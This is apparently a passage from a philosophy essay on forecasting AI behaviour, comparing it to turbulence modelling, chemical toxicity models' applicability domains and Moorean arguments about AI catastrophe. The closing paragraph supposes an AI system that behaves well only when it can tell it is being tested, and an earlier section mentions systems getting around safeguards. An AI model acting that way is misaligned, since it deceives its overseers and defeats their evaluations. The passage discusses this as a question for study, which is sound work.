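Physicists trying to combine gravity with quantum mechanics don't know the right equations. Developers of a neural network know exactly how it turns an input into an output, because they wrote the program and have all the weights, but they lack a shorter description of what it will do. Their problem is more like that of engineers studying turbulence, who have had good equations for a long time but usually can't solve them in full. A complete simulation takes roughly a thousand times more computation when the Reynolds number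 is ten times larger.

A language model with 70 billion weights typically needs about 140 billion additions and multiplications per token. A person doing one operation per second would need about 2.2 million years to produce a 500-token answer. A computer can do the same work in seconds, but the list of operations doesn't explain the answer or show what would happen if the user changed the question.

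Misner calls a law "evanescent" in a domain where it becomes irrelevant, useless or misleading. One of his examples is the Schrödinger equation, a basic law of quantum mechanics, which is evanescent in molecular genetics. Geneticists accept the equation but explain inheritance with genes. Engineers can use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe a gas without tracking individual molecules, but nobody has comparable equations for a neural network's behavior that leave out its individual weights.

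Engineers found where the fluid equations fail by comparing them with particle simulations. Similarly, researchers can compare people's expectations of a model with what it does when run, without needing a theory of its behaviour. Running the model can therefore partly replace a successor theory for checking these expectations, which weakens the second premise for systems that already exist.

But running a model can't fully replace a successor theory. The particle simulations came with a theory that suggested which ratios to calculate, whereas running a model gives one answer at a time. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and although most are nonsense, nobody could test more than a tiny share of the sensible ones. The equations also leave out everything outside the network, including what users will ask and what a system will find when it searches the web. And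 nobody has the weights of a system that hasn't been built yet, so the second premise still holds for the judgments in the dispute about disaster.

### How chemists set limits by experience

Chemists often have to predict whether a compound is poisonous without a theory that would let them calculate it. They know the equations for atoms and electrons but can't solve them for a whole animal. Instead they fit a model to compounds already tested and use it to predict the toxicity of others.

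In 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, agreed that a model for use in regulation should have a defined **applicability domain**, the range of compounds for which its predictions are supposed to be reliable. European Union law allows a company to submit a model's prediction instead of a laboratory test only if the compound is inside that domain, among other conditions.

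Many of these domains depend on distance from the compounds used to build the model. Suppose chemists fit a straight line to 20 compounds, using a single property such as how readily each dissolves in fat. One common measure of distance is the leverage:

h = (1 + z²) / 20

Here z is how far a new compound is from the average of the 20, in standard deviations. If the straight line is right, the typical error of a prediction is the ordinary scatter of the data multiplied by √(1 + h). A common limit for h is three times the number of fitted constants divided by the number of compounds. A straight line has two constants, so with 20 compounds the limit is 0.3, and h reaches it when z is about 2.2.

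| Distance z | Leverage h | Typical error ÷ ordinary scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 5.05 | 2.46 |

In the last row, the error is less than two and a half times the ordinary scatter even ten standard deviations away, but the formula assumes that the same straight line continues that far. If such compounds poison animals in a different way, the error could be any size, and the leverage wouldn't show it. Chemists can use the limit of 0.3 to identify compounds they have little evidence about, but not to learn how the pattern changes beyond that point.

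Distance from the training data predicts errors to some extent. In 2004, Robert Sheridan and colleagues at the drug company Merck found that models were more accurate for molecules that closely resembled one in the training data. Similar molecules can still behave very differently. Methanol differs from ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, yet 10 millilitres of methanol can blind a person.

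Disagreement between models can be a better warning of error than distance from the training data. In 2008, Igor Tetko and colleagues compared six measures on twelve models that predict how toxic compounds are to a single-celled organism. The measure that best separated small errors from large ones was how much the predictions varied across a group of models.

A version for human judges of AI would need a large record of what people expected AI systems to do and what the systems did. The survey by Vafa and colleagues is a start. This version would also need a measure of how similar two tasks are. The ADeLe ratings of what tasks demand could provide one, though people's errors may depend on other features, such as how a request is worded. Someone would then have to check, on tasks left out of the record, whether people's errors grow as tasks become less similar to those in the record. Users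 would have to choose how much error to tolerate, and researchers would have to repeat the work when a new model changed the pattern of errors.

Researchers could use disagreement in the same way, by asking many people separately what a system will do and treating a wide spread of answers as a warning. This would fail wherever everyone shares a mistaken assumption. For example, people who have all used the same few chatbots could easily agree and be wrong.

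With such a record, a question about a system far more capable than any in the data would clearly be outside the domain. Knowing that would be useful even though nobody would know exactly where the boundary was.

### Does "AI is different" protect a claim from evidence?

People who fear advanced AI often reject comparisons with past technologies because they think AI is different in kind. Some critics object that this makes their claim impossible to refute. If a critic points out that earlier technologies didn't end in catastrophe, the reply is that none of them was superintelligent. If the critic names an obstacle, such as the time it takes to build factories, the reply is that enough intelligence would find a way around it. Since nobody has specified the future system in detail, people who fear it can always find some way it differs from the comparison. They can also dismiss evidence from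 present systems, because their claim is about later ones.

The critics add that people struggle to explain even past events. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to output. Predicting an unprecedented system from an idea of what intelligence can do should be even harder.

One reply is that history is a better guide to some questions than to others. The spread of earlier technologies may be a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI. But electricity and television not automating all mental work is weak evidence about whether AI will, because it is much clearer how AI could. On this view, there is no good alternative to reasoning from concepts about whether people could lose control of AI, though such reasoning can easily overstate or understate the risk.

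The objection works against someone who says only that AI is different. Physicists who say that Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light can also say how large the error should be at a tenth of that speed, and experimenters can check. Someone who expects superintelligent systems to get around any safeguard could likewise say how often weaker systems should do so, how that rate should change as they improve, and which results would count against the claim.

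Past technologies aren't necessarily a safe guide. If AI systems become much more capable than people, a forecast based on railways or the internet also extends a pattern beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it. A critic who relies on such a forecast should be able to say why the pattern would continue.

### What an unknown boundary does to a Moorean argument

When a compound is outside a model's applicability domain, chemists treat a prediction of "harmless" as less reliable than usual and look for other evidence, but they don't assume the compound is poisonous. Similarly, when an argument about AI is outside the domain where our sense of absurdity is reliable, the feeling that its conclusion is absurd is weaker evidence against it, but that doesn't make the conclusion true.

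Suppose all the other evidence gives the conclusion a 10% chance of being true. Suppose also that where a person's sense of absurdity works, they find 90% of false conclusions of this kind absurd and 9% of true ones. Where it doesn't work, they find half of the false ones and half of the true ones absurd. The table shows how likely the conclusion is to be true once they have found it absurd.

| Chance that the sense of absurdity works here | Chance that the conclusion is true |
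|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
| 0% | 10% |

Doubting the intuition moves the answer back towards 10% but never above it. To go higher, one would need a reason to think that true conclusions in this area seem absurd more often than false ones. Relativity seemed absurd, but so did many false theories, so that example isn't enough.

Some of the premises behind the 10% figure, about what much smarter systems would do, also rest on intuition applied to equally untested conditions. A person who discounts the critic's sense of absurdity because the conditions are untested should also discount their own sense that those premises are obvious.

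A critic can sometimes make a stronger argument by judging how reliable the people making a claim are, rather than the claim itself. *Small-r realism* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who couldn't prove that flying saucers were impossible but thought the reports more likely came from "the known irrational characteristics of terrestrial intelligence". He had far more experience of human error than of alien visitors. Someone who doubts that AI will cause a disaster could similarly rely on how often people have wrongly predicted disasters. Readers can check that record, though they would still argue about which past predictions are similar enough to count.

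Rinard thinks that even a purely theoretical argument can overturn common sense, if each of its premises deserves more belief than the common-sense claim it contradicts. That test seems too easy to pass. Suppose a person is 80% sure of the claim and 90% sure of each of three premises, and treats all four as independent until they notice that they can't all be true. They should then be about 52% sure of the claim and 35% sure that all the premises are true, so they should still favor the claim, although they began more confident in each premise. But if doubts about where intuition is reliable had first lowered their confidence in the claim from 80% to 50%, they should end up about 21% sure of the claim and 57% sure of the premises together. An unknown boundary can therefore change which side they should favor, but only when the premises are already strong.

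Thinking harder may not reveal that an intuition is badly wrong. Kelly argues that if people's ordinary beliefs were radically mistaken, even a good philosophical method might not lead them to the truth, because they would have to reason from those beliefs. He doesn't count this as a fault in the method, since good scientific methods also fail when all the available evidence is misleading.

Kelly's solution, a surprising prediction that comes true, may not settle a question about AI, because two explanations can fit the same observations, as relativity and its neo-Lorentzian rival do. A system that behaves well in every test may be reliable, or it may behave well only when it can tell that people are testing it. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations. People would need a situation in which the two predict different behaviour and which they could observe safely.
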